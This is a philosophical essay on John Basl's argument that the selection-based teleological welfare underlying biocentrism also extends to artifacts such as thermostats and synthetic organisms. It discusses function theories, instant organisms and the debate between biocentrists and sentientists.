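# If Artifacts Have Interests: John Basl's Dilemma for Life-Centered Ethics

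## Biocentrism and the dilemma in outline

Biocentrism is the view that all living organisms, and only living organisms, matter morally for their own sake. Philosophers also call it the ethic of life, a name that goes back to Albert Schweitzer and his reverence for everything with a will to live. On this view, a fern or a bacterium has some moral claim on us, however small, because things can go well or badly for it even if it has no mind. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, the philosopher John Basl (2019) agrees that plants and bacteria have a welfare, but argues that biocentrism fails anyway because the best explanation of that welfare also applies to artifacts such as can openers and computers. Biocentrists must then either extend moral concern to artifacts or concede that this kind of welfare does not matter morally.

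Acid rain strips a sugar maple of its leaves in late summer. A bacterium that biologists built in a laboratory starves because someone withholds its nutrients. Someone drops a thermostat, and it stops regulating the temperature of the room. In which of these cases has anything been harmed, apart from whatever its owners or admirers have lost? The familiar answer is that the maple has been harmed and the thermostat has not. Basl, in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, describes the thought behind this answer as a central dogma of environmental ethics: organisms have goods that are due moral consideration, and artifacts, because of some fundamental difference, do not. The bacterium fits badly into that scheme because it is both an organism and an artifact. The example is realistic, since by 2010 biologists had put a chemically synthesized genome into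 a bacterial host, where it controlled the cell.

### Moral status and moral considerability

A thing has moral status, in the broadest sense, when people have some reason not to treat it however they like. Very few things lack such status. Basl imagines a large rock on his own land, with a sign saying that he loves its shape. A passer-by who wants to smash the rock has a reason not to, though perhaps not a decisive one. That reason would disappear if the rock lay unowned in a field. The rock therefore has only *indirect* moral status, which depends on its relation to somebody else, while Basl has *direct* status, which depends on no such relation.

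Ownership is one of several relations that give a thing indirect status. People depend on forests, so they have reason not to destroy them even if no tree matters for its own sake. Kant thought it wrong to mistreat a dog because doing so might harden a person toward other people. Everyone in this debate accepts that a thermostat on somebody's wall has indirect status because somebody owns it, and their disagreement is about direct status.

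More exactly, it is about *moral considerability*. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl (2014) takes this term from Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 article "On Being Morally Considerable". A thing is morally considerable when moral agents ought to give its interests some weight for its own sake. An *interest* is something that makes a thing better or worse off, whether or not the thing is aware of it. A thing has a *welfare*, or a good of its own, if events can benefit or harm it in a way that does not reduce to benefits or harms to others.

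Considerability therefore requires both that a thing have interests and that moral agents ought to heed them. A thing could have interests that moral agents need not heed, and much of what follows depends on that possibility. The definition also doesn't specify how much a considerable thing's interests matter. If a maple is considerable, we should take its interests into account when our actions will affect it appreciably, but those interests may matter less than a child's or even a squirrel's.

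Which things are considerable? Environmental ethics took shape as a branch of philosophy in the early 1970s, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) recounts, it began as a challenge to anthropocentrism, the view that human beings alone matter for their own sake or that they matter far more than anything else. Kent Dunnington, in his review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, sets out the wider answers on offer:

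- *Sentientism* is the view that all and only beings capable of conscious experience, usually of pleasure and pain, are morally considerable. Peter Singer is its best-known defender. A sentientist leaves out the maple, the bacterium and the thermostat alike.
- *Biocentrism* takes in the maple and the bacterium and leaves out the thermostat.
- *Holism* is the view that some wholes, such as species or ecosystems, matter morally for their own sake. A holist may care about the forest, or about sugar maples as a species, over and above any one tree. Aldo Leopold's "land ethic" of 1949 inspired this line of thought, and in the 1970s Holmes Rolston argued that species are usually more valuable than individual specimens.

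### Having an interest and taking one

In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have standing in court. Joel Feinberg replied two years later that only things with interests can have legal or moral standing, because an advocate's job is to represent interests. The question then became whether trees have interests.

Basl describes two ways sentientists deny that plants have interests. Singer treats talk of a plant's interests as incoherent. Feinberg treats it as indirect talk about sentient beings, so that acid is bad for a maple only in the sense that people would like the maple to flourish. Biocentrists such as Paul Taylor and Gary Varner reply by distinguishing *taking* an interest from *having* one. Taking an interest in something means caring about it or having some other attitude toward it, which requires a mind. Having an interest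 in something means that it is good for you, which they argue requires no attitude. A smoker may have an interest in quitting without caring about it at all.

Weed killer is a particular problem for Feinberg's reading. People buy it because it is bad for weeds, so "bad for weeds" is hard to interpret as "bad for people." Basl does not consider this decisive, since the way people talk is at best a starting point.

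The smoker's case suggests that a being can have a particular interest without a matching attitude. But the smoker has a mind, and a sentientist can explain why quitting is good for him by pointing to the pain it would spare him or the plans it would let him carry out. His case leaves open whether a being with no attitudes can have interests, and Basl calls the example controversial. The distinction allows for the maple to have interests but doesn't show that it has any. To show that it does, a biocentrist has to identify something about the tree that makes acid rain bad for it, without relying on anyone's preferences or an arbitrary choice of standard.

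### The welfare approach

Sentientists and biocentrists share a method that Basl calls the *welfare approach*. They decide whether something has moral status by asking whether it has a welfare. Sentientists argue that a maple has no welfare and therefore exclude it, while biocentrists argue that it has one and include it. Biocentrists then exclude thermostats and ecosystems by arguing that these have no welfare. Both groups reject holism, mostly for the same reasons.

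They disagree about what welfare is. If a being's welfare consists entirely in its conscious states, as hedonists think, or in how well the world fits its preferences, then a maple has no welfare. A biocentrist therefore needs an objective-list theory, on which facts other than a being's mental states can make its life better or worse. Dunnington gives the example of Aristotle, for whom a person without true friends lacks a flourishing life even if she mistakenly believes she has them. But an objective-list theory does not by itself give plants a welfare, because one could hold that friendship and the like are good only for beings with minds.

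Dunnington also points out that both sides usually assume, without saying so, that whatever has a welfare thereby has moral status. Critics of biocentrism have typically granted this and disputed whether plants have a welfare. Basl instead argues at length that the maple has a welfare, then contests the step from welfare to moral status. His argument threatens biocentrists in a way the older objections did not, because they cannot answer it by defending the interests of plants, which he already accepts.

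### The four premises

In outline, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. Nonsentient organisms are morally considerable because they have a good of their own.
2. That good rests on their teleological organization (their having parts and processes that exist for the sake of certain ends), which in turn rests on selection.
3. Artifacts have a good of the same kind on the same basis.
4. The same kind of good has the same claim to be considered, wherever it occurs.

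Premise 1 is the biocentrist's own claim. Premise 2 adds an explanation missing from the distinction between having and taking an interest. Acid rain is bad for the maple because it frustrates the ends of the tree's parts, which have those ends because of what natural selection favored in the tree's ancestors. Premise 3 applies the same reasoning to the thermostat, whose makers chose its parts for their effect on room temperature. *Teleological welfare* is welfare that a thing has because its ends can be helped or hindered, and it does not require a mind. Premise 4 requires consistency. If two things have the same kind of welfare, anyone who counts one and ignores the other owes a reason, and being alive is such a reason only if it adds something relevant.

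If teleological welfare counts, then the thermostat is morally considerable along with the maple. This is the first horn of the dilemma, and it leads the biocentrist to a position Basl calls *teleocentrism*. That position may or may not be tolerable, but it is no longer biocentrism, because living organisms are no longer the only things that are morally considerable. Giving the thermostat's good very little weight does not help, because Premise 4 concerns whether a good counts at all.

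On the second horn of the dilemma, teleological welfare does not count morally. The thermostat then has no moral claim on us, but neither does the maple, because its good is of the same kind. Premise 1 is therefore false, and the biocentrist who excludes artifacts this way loses the reason for including plants.

The loss of that reason does not prove that plants lack direct moral status. Dunnington suggests that biocentrists could try to base the status of plants on something other than welfare. In response to this kind of move, Basl argues that biocentrists are committed to at least part of the welfare approach, because they have relied on it to exclude ecosystems and artifacts and have often criticized the alternatives that holists offer. This argument has force against biocentrists who reason that way. Someone who never accepted that status depends on welfare could reject it, but would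 then have to explain what else makes a bacterium matter when a thermostat does not.

If a biocentrist says that the thermostat's good does not count because people designed the thermostat for their own use, the same rule would exclude a laboratory bacterium designed for human use, even though it is alive. If she says instead that the bacterium counts because it is alive, she needs to explain what life contributes beyond the teleological organization that the bacterium shares with the thermostat.

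The later sections test different parts of the argument. "How selection history gives a plant a good of its own" tests premise 2, and "Why artifacts seem to have the same kind of good" tests premise 3. "Whether another account of a thing's good would spare biocentrism" returns to premise 2 with the rival organizational account, on which a system's ends come from its present work of maintaining itself, whatever its history. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Sune Holm (2017) examines that account as a way out of the biocentrist's difficulty with artifacts, which Holm calls a problem of scope. The sections on the two horns test premises 1 and 4 together, since choosing between the horns means deciding whether this kind of good counts morally at all. The section on sentientists and environmental ethicists covers which premise each camp would give up, and the last section evaluates all four premises.

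### Three versions of the dilemma

Basl's argument has appeared in several forms, and it is easy to answer one of them while believing that one has answered another.

In a 2013 paper on synthetic organisms, Basl and the philosopher Ronald Sandler posed a dilemma about what has a good, leaving aside whose good matters. If the selection-based account of ends is correct, thermostats have a good of their own, which sounds wrong. If the account is false, nobody has a non-arbitrary way of saying what is good for a maple. Basl and Sandler accepted that artifacts have a good. They thought this less troubling than it sounds, because having a good is necessary but not sufficient for moral considerability. A biocentrist could agree and still give thermostats no moral weight, if she could find a reason why the maple's good counts and the thermostat's does not. In effect, the paper leaves premise 4 undecided.

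As Dunnington describes the 2019 book's dilemma, it assumes that anything with a welfare has direct moral status. Either nonsentient organisms have no welfare, or the basis for their welfare also gives direct moral status to many things that are not living organisms. These include corkscrews and computers, as well as certain groups of organisms, because natural selection sometimes acts on groups as well as on individuals. In Basl's view, it rarely acts on whole species and never on ecosystems, so this argument gives holists little support. Given that assumption, a biocentrist who wants to exclude corkscrews must deny that a maple can fare well or badly at all.

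Under the four premises above, by contrast, the maple and the thermostat both have a welfare on either horn, and the only question is whether welfare of that kind counts morally. This version is closest to the sixth chapter of the book, where Basl argues that there are no grounds for treating the welfare of nonsentient organisms as morally significant while denying significance to the same kind of welfare in artifacts and biological collectives. A sentientist who denies that plants have any welfare can answer Dunnington's version by accepting the horn that already fits her view. To answer the four premises, she would have to show that premise 2 is mistaken and that the maple's ends, whatever their history, give it no good at all.

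## How selection history gives a plant a good of its own

A sugar maple drops its leaves every autumn without harm, but when acid rain strips them in late summer, biocentrists say that the tree has been harmed. The loss of leaves can't fully explain the harm, since the tree loses them either way, and a maple can't mind either loss. Basl develops his account of what makes the late-summer loss bad for the tree in *The Etiological Account of Teleological Welfare*, the third chapter of his 2019 book, where he looks for a definition of a plant's good that is nonarbitrary, nonderivative and subject-relative.

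### Three requirements

A definition is *nonarbitrary* if objective facts settle what is good for the plant, rather than what people care about or imagine they would want if they were trees. A definition is *nonderivative* if the plant's good does not reduce to the good of something else. In *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, Basl shows that it is possible to meet one of these requirements without the other. A biologist might conclude from facts about a parasite that its host has the end of feeding it. That end has an objective basis, but it is really the parasite's end. A child who attributes a goal to a stone makes the opposite mistake, because the goal is supposedly the stone's own but the child made it up.

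*Subject-relativity* means that the good must be good *for* the plant. A mountain's beauty might make the world better without being good for the mountain.

Because a maple has no pleasures or desires of its own, biocentrists rely on an objective-list theory of its welfare. If its welfare depended on someone else's desires, the tree's good would be derivative.

A biocentrist needs a reason for counting sunlight, water and leaves until October as good for maples and leaving other things out, or the list would be arbitrary. Basl's reason is that maples have ends. Growing tall and wide is good for the tree because it helps the tree soak up the sun, which helps it survive and reproduce. But the ends need an objective source too, because someone could make up a list of ends as easily as a list of goods.

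### Wright's definition

Biocentrists found that source in a debate about what biologists mean by "function." In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing X is to do Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z happens as a result of X's being there.

People have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the heart's presence, so pumping is the heart's function. The heart's presence also results in a thumping noise, but thumping isn't its function, because it doesn't explain why people have hearts. A silent heart that pumped equally well would have served our ancestors just as well. The requirement that a function result from the thing's presence rules out other cases. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to hemoglobin, but the binding is how the oxygen gets there, not a result of its presence, so binding to hemoglobin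 isn't its function.

Through natural selection, a trait's effects in earlier generations can explain why the trait is present today. Suppose that nectar attracted pollinators to a flower's ancestors, and that those ancestors left more offspring as a result. The flower now makes nectar because of those insect visits, which all happened before it existed.

Because past selection explains what a part's function is, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it defective. Biocentrists need such failures to be possible, since nothing could be bad for a plant if its parts had only the functions they were performing successfully.

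Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says that Wright's article changed the direction of the whole debate and that much of the later literature refines Wright's idea. In the most prominent refinement, the *selected-effect theory*, a trait's function is roughly the contribution that led natural selection to preserve it.

### From functions to ends

Wright wanted a single analysis that would cover every function and nothing else. Basl and Sandler think this was too ambitious, because people talk about functions for different purposes in evolutionary biology, anatomy, medicine and engineering. An anatomist can describe the heart's role in circulation without mentioning its history, but a biologist who asks why animals have hearts needs that history. Basl and Sandler therefore accept that there are several kinds of function, each appropriate in its own setting.

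This pluralism lets biocentrists stay out of a long dispute. They need only the claim that selection gives parts ends, so that nectar is there *in order to* attract pollinators, whether or not Wright is correct about the word "function." Basl describes them as piggybacking on the theory of functions without having to endorse it.

Biocentrists might instead try to ground an organism's ends in another account of function. In 1975, Cummins objected that philosophers had merely assumed that naming a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart contributes to circulation, but its thumping also contributes to the body's capacity to reveal heart disease through a stethoscope, and which contribution counts as a function depends on what someone is studying. Bigelow and Pargetter define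 functions by their contribution to fitness. If a stain on a maple's bark happened to make loggers pass over the tree, the stain would improve the tree's chances of survival, but it wouldn't be there for that purpose. They describe their account as related to Christopher Boorse's "goal theory," which defines functions as contributions to an organism's goals.

Basl and Sandler object that all three accounts describe what a part does without implying that the part is there to do it. They add that even Arno Wouters, who criticizes selection-based accounts of function, admits that such accounts are suited to explaining purposes, though he sees no use for purposes in biology.

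The complaint fits Boorse least well, because his account does mention goals. To apply it to him, Basl and Sandler would have to say that he takes an organism's goals for granted or explains them badly. The self-maintenance accounts that Holm examines find those goals in what an organism does now to keep itself going. Basl rejects such accounts and says the selection account is the only viable one for biocentrists.

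### The argument and the sufficiency thesis

Given this account of ends, Basl and Sandler argue as follows:

1. The parts and processes of nonsentient organisms are there because selection favored what they did in the organisms' ancestors.
2. If selection explains a thing's parts and processes in this way, the thing is teleologically organized.
3. If a thing is teleologically organized, it has a good of its own, and its ends supply the content of that good.
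4. Therefore, nonsentient organisms have a good of their own.

Step 3 is the *sufficiency thesis*. It implies that some things are good for a maple, namely whatever resources, conditions and treatment help the tree achieve its ends, and that whatever hinders those ends is bad for it. The thesis does not refer to life or natural origins, so the same argument seems to work for a thermostat.

Step 1 is a claim about evolution that allows for exceptions. Chance also affects which traits spread, and some traits may be useful to a plant even though selection never favored them for that use. The argument requires only that selection explain enough of the plant's parts to give the plant ends.

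Step 2 is difficult because a whole doesn't automatically have ends just because its parts do. Basl points out that a clock differs from a pile of the same parts. If purposeful parts were enough, an animal's endocrine system would also be a teleologically organized whole, and perhaps an ecosystem would be too. Basl's solution is to assign the ends to the level at which selection operated. Hearts spread because they helped whole animals survive and reproduce, so those ends belong to the animal.

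He builds this solution into the definitions in his 2019 book, which Moosavi quotes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Something is good for a nonsentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. An organism has a given end if and only if there was selection for that end in its ancestral population, at the level of individual organisms. These definitions don't use the word "function". As worded, the definition of an end covers only things with ancestors, so a bacterium that biologists built from scratch would need a parallel definition in terms of its designers' choices.

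Basl says it seems true "quite intuitively" that achieving an end is good for the thing that has it. Moosavi agrees in the case of organisms but finds the inference unreliable elsewhere. Eyes are for seeing, for example, but seeing benefits the person rather than the eyes. Similarly, an exercise routine is meant to produce fitness, but the routine doesn't benefit when the person following it gets fit.

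Basl can answer the example of the eyes with his condition about levels, since selection favored whole animals that saw well. But that condition only identifies which entity has the end, not why achieving the end benefits anything, and Moosavi doubts that any fact about causal history could explain that. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, also denies that promoting what selection favored is the same as benefiting the organism. So the selection account meets nonarbitrariness and nonderivativeness more securely than it meets subject-relativity, where Basl relies on an intuition that his critics only partly share.

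### The leaking hose and the dog's leg

In 1976, Boorse attacked Wright's definition with two cases that meet both of its conditions, though nobody would naturally speak of a function in either. In one, a scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can fix it he breathes the escaping gas and passes out. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. According to Wright's definition, the function of the break is therefore to release gas.

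Basl and Sandler reply that the escaping gas explains why the break persists but not why it exists, and that ends depend on why a thing exists. To show the difference, they imagine a new predator that stops flowers from producing pollen, eats their nectar, and kills any flower without nectar. Just after the predator arrives, flowers survive because their nectar feeds it. But they have nectar because it attracted pollinators to their ancestors, so feeding the predator isn't what the nectar is for.

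This reply works, although Basl and Sandler explain it confusingly. They compare the break to a trait that selection favors for helping an organism survive, and say that this kind of selection doesn't generate ends. Yet many traits spread because they kept plants alive, and Basl and Sandler themselves say that poison ivy secretes toxins to protect itself. Inheritance distinguishes the two cases better. Poison ivy has its toxins because toxins protected earlier plants, whereas the break in the hose doesn't come from earlier breaks that released gas.

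Moosavi takes two similar cases from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In the first, a stick floating down a river lodges against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. Basl and Sandler could answer this as they answered the hose, because the backwash explains only why the stick stays. The second case, clay crystals, is harder to answer. Bedau argues that populations of these simple replicating structures can meet the conditions for natural selection, so a crystal might have some of its features because of what those features did for earlier crystals. If such a history is enough to give something ends, and having ends is enough to give it a good of its own, then clay crystals have a good of their own. Basl and Sandler could accept this, as they do for thermostats, but it makes the sufficiency thesis harder to believe. If they want to exclude the crystals, they have to identify something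 besides a history of selection that a maple has and the crystals lack.

Boorse's other case is a man who kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg because he wants to cause it pain. The pain results from the fracture, and the fracture is there because the man wanted that result. Basl and Sandler answer that an intention can make a thing function *as* something without giving it that function. If someone props a door open with a laptop, the laptop functions as a doorstop, but holding doors open is not the laptop's function. Grim (1977) had already drawn this distinction in a discussion of Boorse in *Further Notes on Functions*, with the example of a stuffed moose head that functions as a hat rack in his study.

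Basl and Sandler have no rule for telling the two apart. They say they know of no well-developed account of how intentions and actions combine to give a thing a function. This is a bigger problem for artifacts than for plants, whose ends don't usually depend on anyone's intentions.

They also concede that a fracture could have the purpose of causing pain. Suppose experimenters break the legs of a group of dogs to study how pain affects the brain. Each fracture then has the purpose of causing pain, but the pain is still bad for the dog. An end inside an organism is therefore not always the organism's own, and Basl needs his condition about levels to distinguish the two.

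### A flower formed by chance

Suppose some molecules come together by chance to form a flower internally identical to one that evolved. Philosophers call such a thing an *instant organism*, and the most famous example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987. Both flowers make nectar, attract pollinators, photosynthesize and absorb carbon dioxide. According to the selection account, only the evolved flower does these things for the sake of survival and reproduction.

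Basl and Sandler conclude that the instant flower has no good of its own, so drought can't be bad for it. The sufficiency thesis alone doesn't imply this, because it leaves open whether a thing without ends could have a good on some other basis. Basl's 2019 definition does imply it, because it says that something is good for a nonsentient organism only if it promotes one of the organism's ends.

This conclusion conflicts with two principles:

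- *Strong equivalence:* If two things are intrinsically identical, either both have a good of their own or neither does, and if both do, the same things are good for them.
- *Weak equivalence:* If two things are intrinsically identical, either both have a good of their own or neither does.

The two flowers violate both principles, but strong equivalence also fails in less exotic cases. Suppose biologists assemble an exact copy of a wild bacterium because they want a chemical it gives off as waste. Secreting the chemical would be an end of the copy but only a byproduct in the original, so blocking the secretion could be bad for the copy but harmless to the original.

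Some versions of the account conflict with weak equivalence even more often. To criticize Gary Varner's view that interests require natural selection, Holm imagined Arto, an artificial organism designed only to sustain itself and reproduce. Basl replied that design is a selection process too, so Arto has interests. He can't give the same reply about the instant flower, which has no selection history of any kind.

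Basl and Sandler admit that the equivalence principles are intuitive. But they also find it plausible that maples have a good, and they think the selection account best explains that good. Since the account conflicts with the equivalence principles, they conclude that the principles are false.

A well-supported theory can justify giving up an appealing principle that conflicts with it, but the main support for this theory is the judgment that things like acid rain are bad for maples. People can make that judgment by watching what happens to a tree, without knowing anything about its ancestors. They would also judge that wilting is bad for the instant flower. Basl and Sandler rely on the judgment about the evolved plant but dismiss the matching judgment about its twin.

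A sentientist has no reason to follow them. She thinks neither flower has a good, so she can keep both equivalence principles and needs no theory of plant welfare. The argument has force only for people already confident that maples have a good, as biocentrists are.

In his reply to Holm, Basl gives reasons for accepting the result that don't depend on the lack of a better theory. An instant dog would have the same psychological interests as any similar dog, so the account doesn't imply that torturing it would be harmless. (Fred Dretske's view that mental representation requires a history of selection would complicate this answer.) For mindless cases, Basl borrows an example from Karen Neander, who imagined winged lions popping into existence and argued that we couldn't tell what their wings were for without knowing something about their selection history. Basl also imagines searching through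 a box of gears for a lost tool and tossing some parts over his shoulder, which happen to land in the arrangement of a clock. He argues that this object doesn't have the end of telling time, so leaving it unwound doesn't frustrate any end.

The lion example shows at most that history determines what a part is for. It doesn't settle whether drought could be bad for a mindless organism without a history. The clock example is more persuasive, but a critic could say that clocks, unlike flowers, get their purposes from the people who make them. The example applies to flowers only if organisms and artifacts get their ends in the same way. Basl states that condition himself, and many biocentrists would reject it.

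A defender of the account could also question how much intuitions about such strange cases should count. Millikan says her theory of functions is not an attempt to analyze what people currently mean by phrases such as "in order to," and a theory of that kind can be acceptable despite some surprising results. But this defense is of limited use to biocentrists, because their case begins with ordinary judgments about what is good and bad for plants.

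It is therefore fair to reject the equivalence principles when arguing against a biocentrist who has no other explanation of why maples have a good. Basl and Sandler accept that their conclusion depends on selection being the only source of ends in mindless things. If another account could explain how both flowers have a good that is neither arbitrary nor derivative, Basl and Sandler would lose their reason for rejecting weak equivalence.

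## Why artifacts seem to have the same kind of good

If selection gives a maple ends of its own, design should give a thermostat ends of its own too. Biocentrists knew about this problem long before Basl wrote about it. Feinberg in 1974 and the philosopher Steve Sapontzis in 1987 objected that machines are also functionally organized, so functional organization can't be enough to give a plant interests.

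### How early biocentrists kept machines out

Paul Taylor answered the objection in *Respect for Nature*, his 1986 defense of biocentrism. He thought that every organism is a goal-directed "center of life," which gives it a point of view in a thin sense. We can judge events as good or bad for a tree even though the tree experiences nothing. According to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, crushing a tree's roots with a bulldozer harms the tree but doesn't hurt it. The same notes say Taylor excluded machines, even those as plainly goal-directed as a guided missile. When someone says her car needs oil, the need belongs to her rather than to the car.

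This answer relies on Taylor's distinction, which Moosavi quotes, between a machine's "derivative" goals and a living thing's "original" goals. A missile has the goal of hitting a target only because somebody wants to hit it, whereas an oak's goal of growing doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

Rolston, in *What do we mean by the intrinsic value and integrity of plants*, describes a plant as a "spontaneous life system" that maintains itself, follows a program in its DNA and checks its performance against the world. He contrasts plants with stones and rivers, which are easy to exclude. A thermostat is harder to exclude, because it also follows a program of sorts, checks the state of the world and makes corrections. It doesn't grow or heal, but what it most obviously lacks is spontaneity, since somebody else chose its setting and switched it on. If that is what excludes the thermostat, Rolston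 needs something like Taylor's distinction between original and derivative goals.

Varner instead drew the boundary by origin, with his requirement that interests come from natural selection.

Other philosophers doubted that environmental ethics could draw its boundaries at all. Janna Thompson challenged it in her 1990 essay "A Refutation of Environmental Ethics." According to *A Defense of Environmental Ethics* (Nelson 1993), she required any ethic to be consistent, non-vacuous and decidable, concluded that environmental ethics failed, and proposed limiting moral considerability to beings with a point of view. Such tests could cause trouble for a biocentrist like Taylor, because a great many things have a good if all it takes is goal-directedness, and if the goals must be "original," we need some way to decide which ones are.

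Nelson replied that Thompson's proposal fails her own tests. Plumwood (1991), in *Ethics and Instrumentalism*, accepted that some of the difficulties Thompson raised are real, but argued that they would defeat environmental ethics only if it could not draw on a wider environmental philosophy. Even with that support, anyone who gives a bacterium moral standing because it is goal-directed still has to explain why a thermostat is different.

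### The argument for artifacts

Basl and Sandler think no such explanation works. Their argument for artifacts differs from their argument for organisms only in its first step and conclusion.

| Step | Nonsentient organisms | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection favored their parts and processes for what these did in the organisms' ancestors. | People selected their parts and processes for what these would do to further people's ends. |
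| 2 | If selection explains a thing's parts and processes in this way, the thing is teleologically organized. | The same. |
| 3 | If a thing is teleologically organized, it has a good of its own, and its ends supply the content of that good. | The same. |
| 4 | Therefore, nonsentient organisms have a good of their own. | Therefore, almost all artifacts have a good of their own. |

The conclusion is about "almost all" artifacts because people make some things by accident. Apart from these accidents, the first step looks easy to defend. There is a reason why a wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart and why a thermos has a lid.

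A biocentrist who accepts the argument for organisms can resist the argument for artifacts either by denying that design is the right kind of selection or by adding a condition to step 2 or 3 that organisms meet and artifacts don't.

The first option has some merit, because design and natural selection are very different processes. In his reply to Holm, Basl says that design need not involve variation, inheritance or differences in fitness, the usual ingredients of natural selection. It involves a designer's intentions and actions, though neither is sufficient.

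The first thermostat shows how natural selection and design differ. A flower makes nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to earlier flowers. No earlier thermostat had regulated anything, so the first one had its parts because of what its inventor expected them to do. An inventor can even build a machine for flying before any machine has flown, and it may never fly.

Still, natural selection and design both explain why a part is there in terms of an effect, past or expected. Basl also notes cases in between, where people who breed animals or run certain computer simulations produce ends by setting up a process that imitates natural selection. It would be odd if a thing's ends became genuine only when its designer used this method. So the difference between the two processes doesn't defeat the argument by itself. A biocentrist needs to explain why the difference affects whether a thing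 has a good.

### Synthetic organisms as a test

Basl and Sandler use synthetic organisms, which are both alive and designed, to test the second option. Their examples include microbes engineered to produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin, and proto-cells that a team at Harvard Medical School built from fatty molecules.

A condition that excludes thermostats because of how or why people made them also excludes a designed bacterium, so a biocentrist who adopts it must say that starving the bacterium does not harm it. A condition based on something the bacterium does, such as responding to changes in its surroundings, may also include some machines.

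A biocentrist might accept that the designed bacterium has no good. Basl and Sandler can't rely on the natural objection that it could be identical to a wild one, because they reject both equivalence principles. They have to rely on the judgment that starving the designed bacterium is bad for it.

### Life and self-repair

Requiring that a thing be alive to have a good separates the cases exactly as most biocentrists would like, grouping the designed bacterium with the maple. Basl and Sandler object that this begs the question. The biocentrist began by saying that plants have a good because they are teleologically organized. Soda cans are teleologically organized too, so she added that the thing must be alive. This requirement excludes soda cans, but it doesn't explain why being alive makes a difference. Taylor and Varner emphasize internal organization and goal-directedness, and Basl and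 Sandler think that artifacts have both.

The biocentrist could refuse to give a further reason, since explanations have to end somewhere. A sentientist may not be able to say much about why pain is bad for the one who feels it. But pain at least seems bad to whoever feels it, whereas nothing seems bad to a bacterium. The biocentrist has also already offered teleological organization as her explanation of what makes things good or bad for a bacterium. That explanation is incomplete if a soda can has the same organization but no good of its own.

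Basl and Sandler give two replies to the idea that organisms have a good of their own, and artifacts don't, because organisms respond to disturbances, repair themselves and metabolize. Their first is that, although a soda can does none of these things, many artifacts are dynamic too. A computer doesn't metabolize, but it depends on electricity from outside, speeds up its fan when its processor gets hot, and quarantines infected files. Requiring this kind of activity would exclude wheelbarrows but not computers, cars or thermostats.

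The second reply is that organisms respond and repair themselves only because evolution happened to favor those abilities. If evolution had gone very differently, there might have been living things without them. That leaves metabolism, which Basl and Sandler suspect is only a minimal condition of being alive. If so, a biocentrist who appeals to metabolism is only repeating that organisms are alive.

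Both replies are weaker than they look. A computer's fan protects its processor, but the computer doesn't make its own processor or grow a new one, whereas a plant, in Rolston's phrase, "composes and recomposes itself." That seems like a bigger difference than the one between a good repair system and a poor one. And even if some possible organisms couldn't repair themselves, self-repair could still matter to the good of those that can.

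The main difficulty is that the selection account gives self-repair no special role. On that account, a maple has the end of healing its wounds because selection favored healing in its ancestors, and a computer has the end of removing viruses because engineers wanted it to. Self-repair is one end among many, and the account doesn't explain why a thing would need it before its other ends could contribute to its good. Someone who thinks a plant has ends because it continually makes itself has a different theory of ends, of the kind Holm examines.

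### Natural origins

Varner's condition excludes every artifact, but Moosavi objects that Varner doesn't explain why it matters whether a thing comes from natural or artificial selection. The condition also excludes designed bacteria, and it may include Bedau's clay crystals.

The best case for caring about natural origins comes from philosophers who find value in evolutionary history. In *Synthetic Biology*, Preston (2008) begins with Aristotle's view that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while artifacts have theirs in their maker. He admits that this distinction is too crude for environmentalists, who approve of some carefully planned things, such as restored wetlands. He looks for a more fundamental break and finds it in organisms that biologists build from scratch.

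Breeders and genetic engineers start with an existing organism and modify it, which is also how evolution works. Even a tobacco plant that glows because scientists gave it firefly genes belongs to an unbroken chain of viable organisms stretching back more than three billion years. An organism that biologists assemble from standard pieces of DNA wouldn't belong to that chain. Preston thinks anyone who believes evolutionary history matters morally should see such an organism as a new and more complete kind of artifact.

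Preston is right that this is a real difference, and it isn't as ad hoc as requiring that a thing be alive. But it doesn't separate organisms from artifacts, because it puts sheepdogs in the same group as wild plants, and a bacterium built from scratch in the same group as thermostats. It also concerns a different kind of value. Leopold admired the ancient ancestry of cranes returning to a marsh. Someone could share his admiration without thinking that a crane's ancestry is why starvation is bad for it. Preston says that his argument is for people who already value evolutionary history, and Basl and Sandler can allow that synthetic organisms have less of this value while still having a good.

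To show that something can have a good without a natural origin, Basl and Sandler describe a *minimal organism*, which has only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. If someone takes away its source of nutrients, it becomes less able to do these things. They think this is enough to show that the organism is worse off, whatever the source of its design.

The example of the starving organism has two weaknesses. First, biologists would make the organism by removing genes from a natural one, so natural selection would still help to explain the genes that remain. Arto, Holm's imaginary designed organism, avoids this problem because natural selection played no part in its origin. The second weakness is harder to fix. Basl and Sandler think that a thing needs a selection history to have a good, but that the selection needn't be natural. That position is consistent, but the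 example doesn't support it, because we can't tell from the organism's present condition which facts about its history matter.

### Other people's intentions

Taylor's claim that a machine's goals are "derivative" could mean that we have to mention people's intentions to explain those goals. For example, to explain why a watch has the parts it has, we have to mention a watchmaker who wanted to build an accurate timepiece. Basl and Sandler call this *explanatory derivativeness*.

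They reply that an organism's ends also depend on other things. Poison ivy secretes toxins for protection, and we can't explain this without mentioning the animals that would otherwise have eaten its ancestors. Taylor could answer that those animals didn't design poison ivy, whereas a watchmaker has a plan. But people's intentions can affect evolution too. When farmers spray their fields to kill weeds, the surviving weeds may pass on a resistance that their descendants have only because of the spraying.

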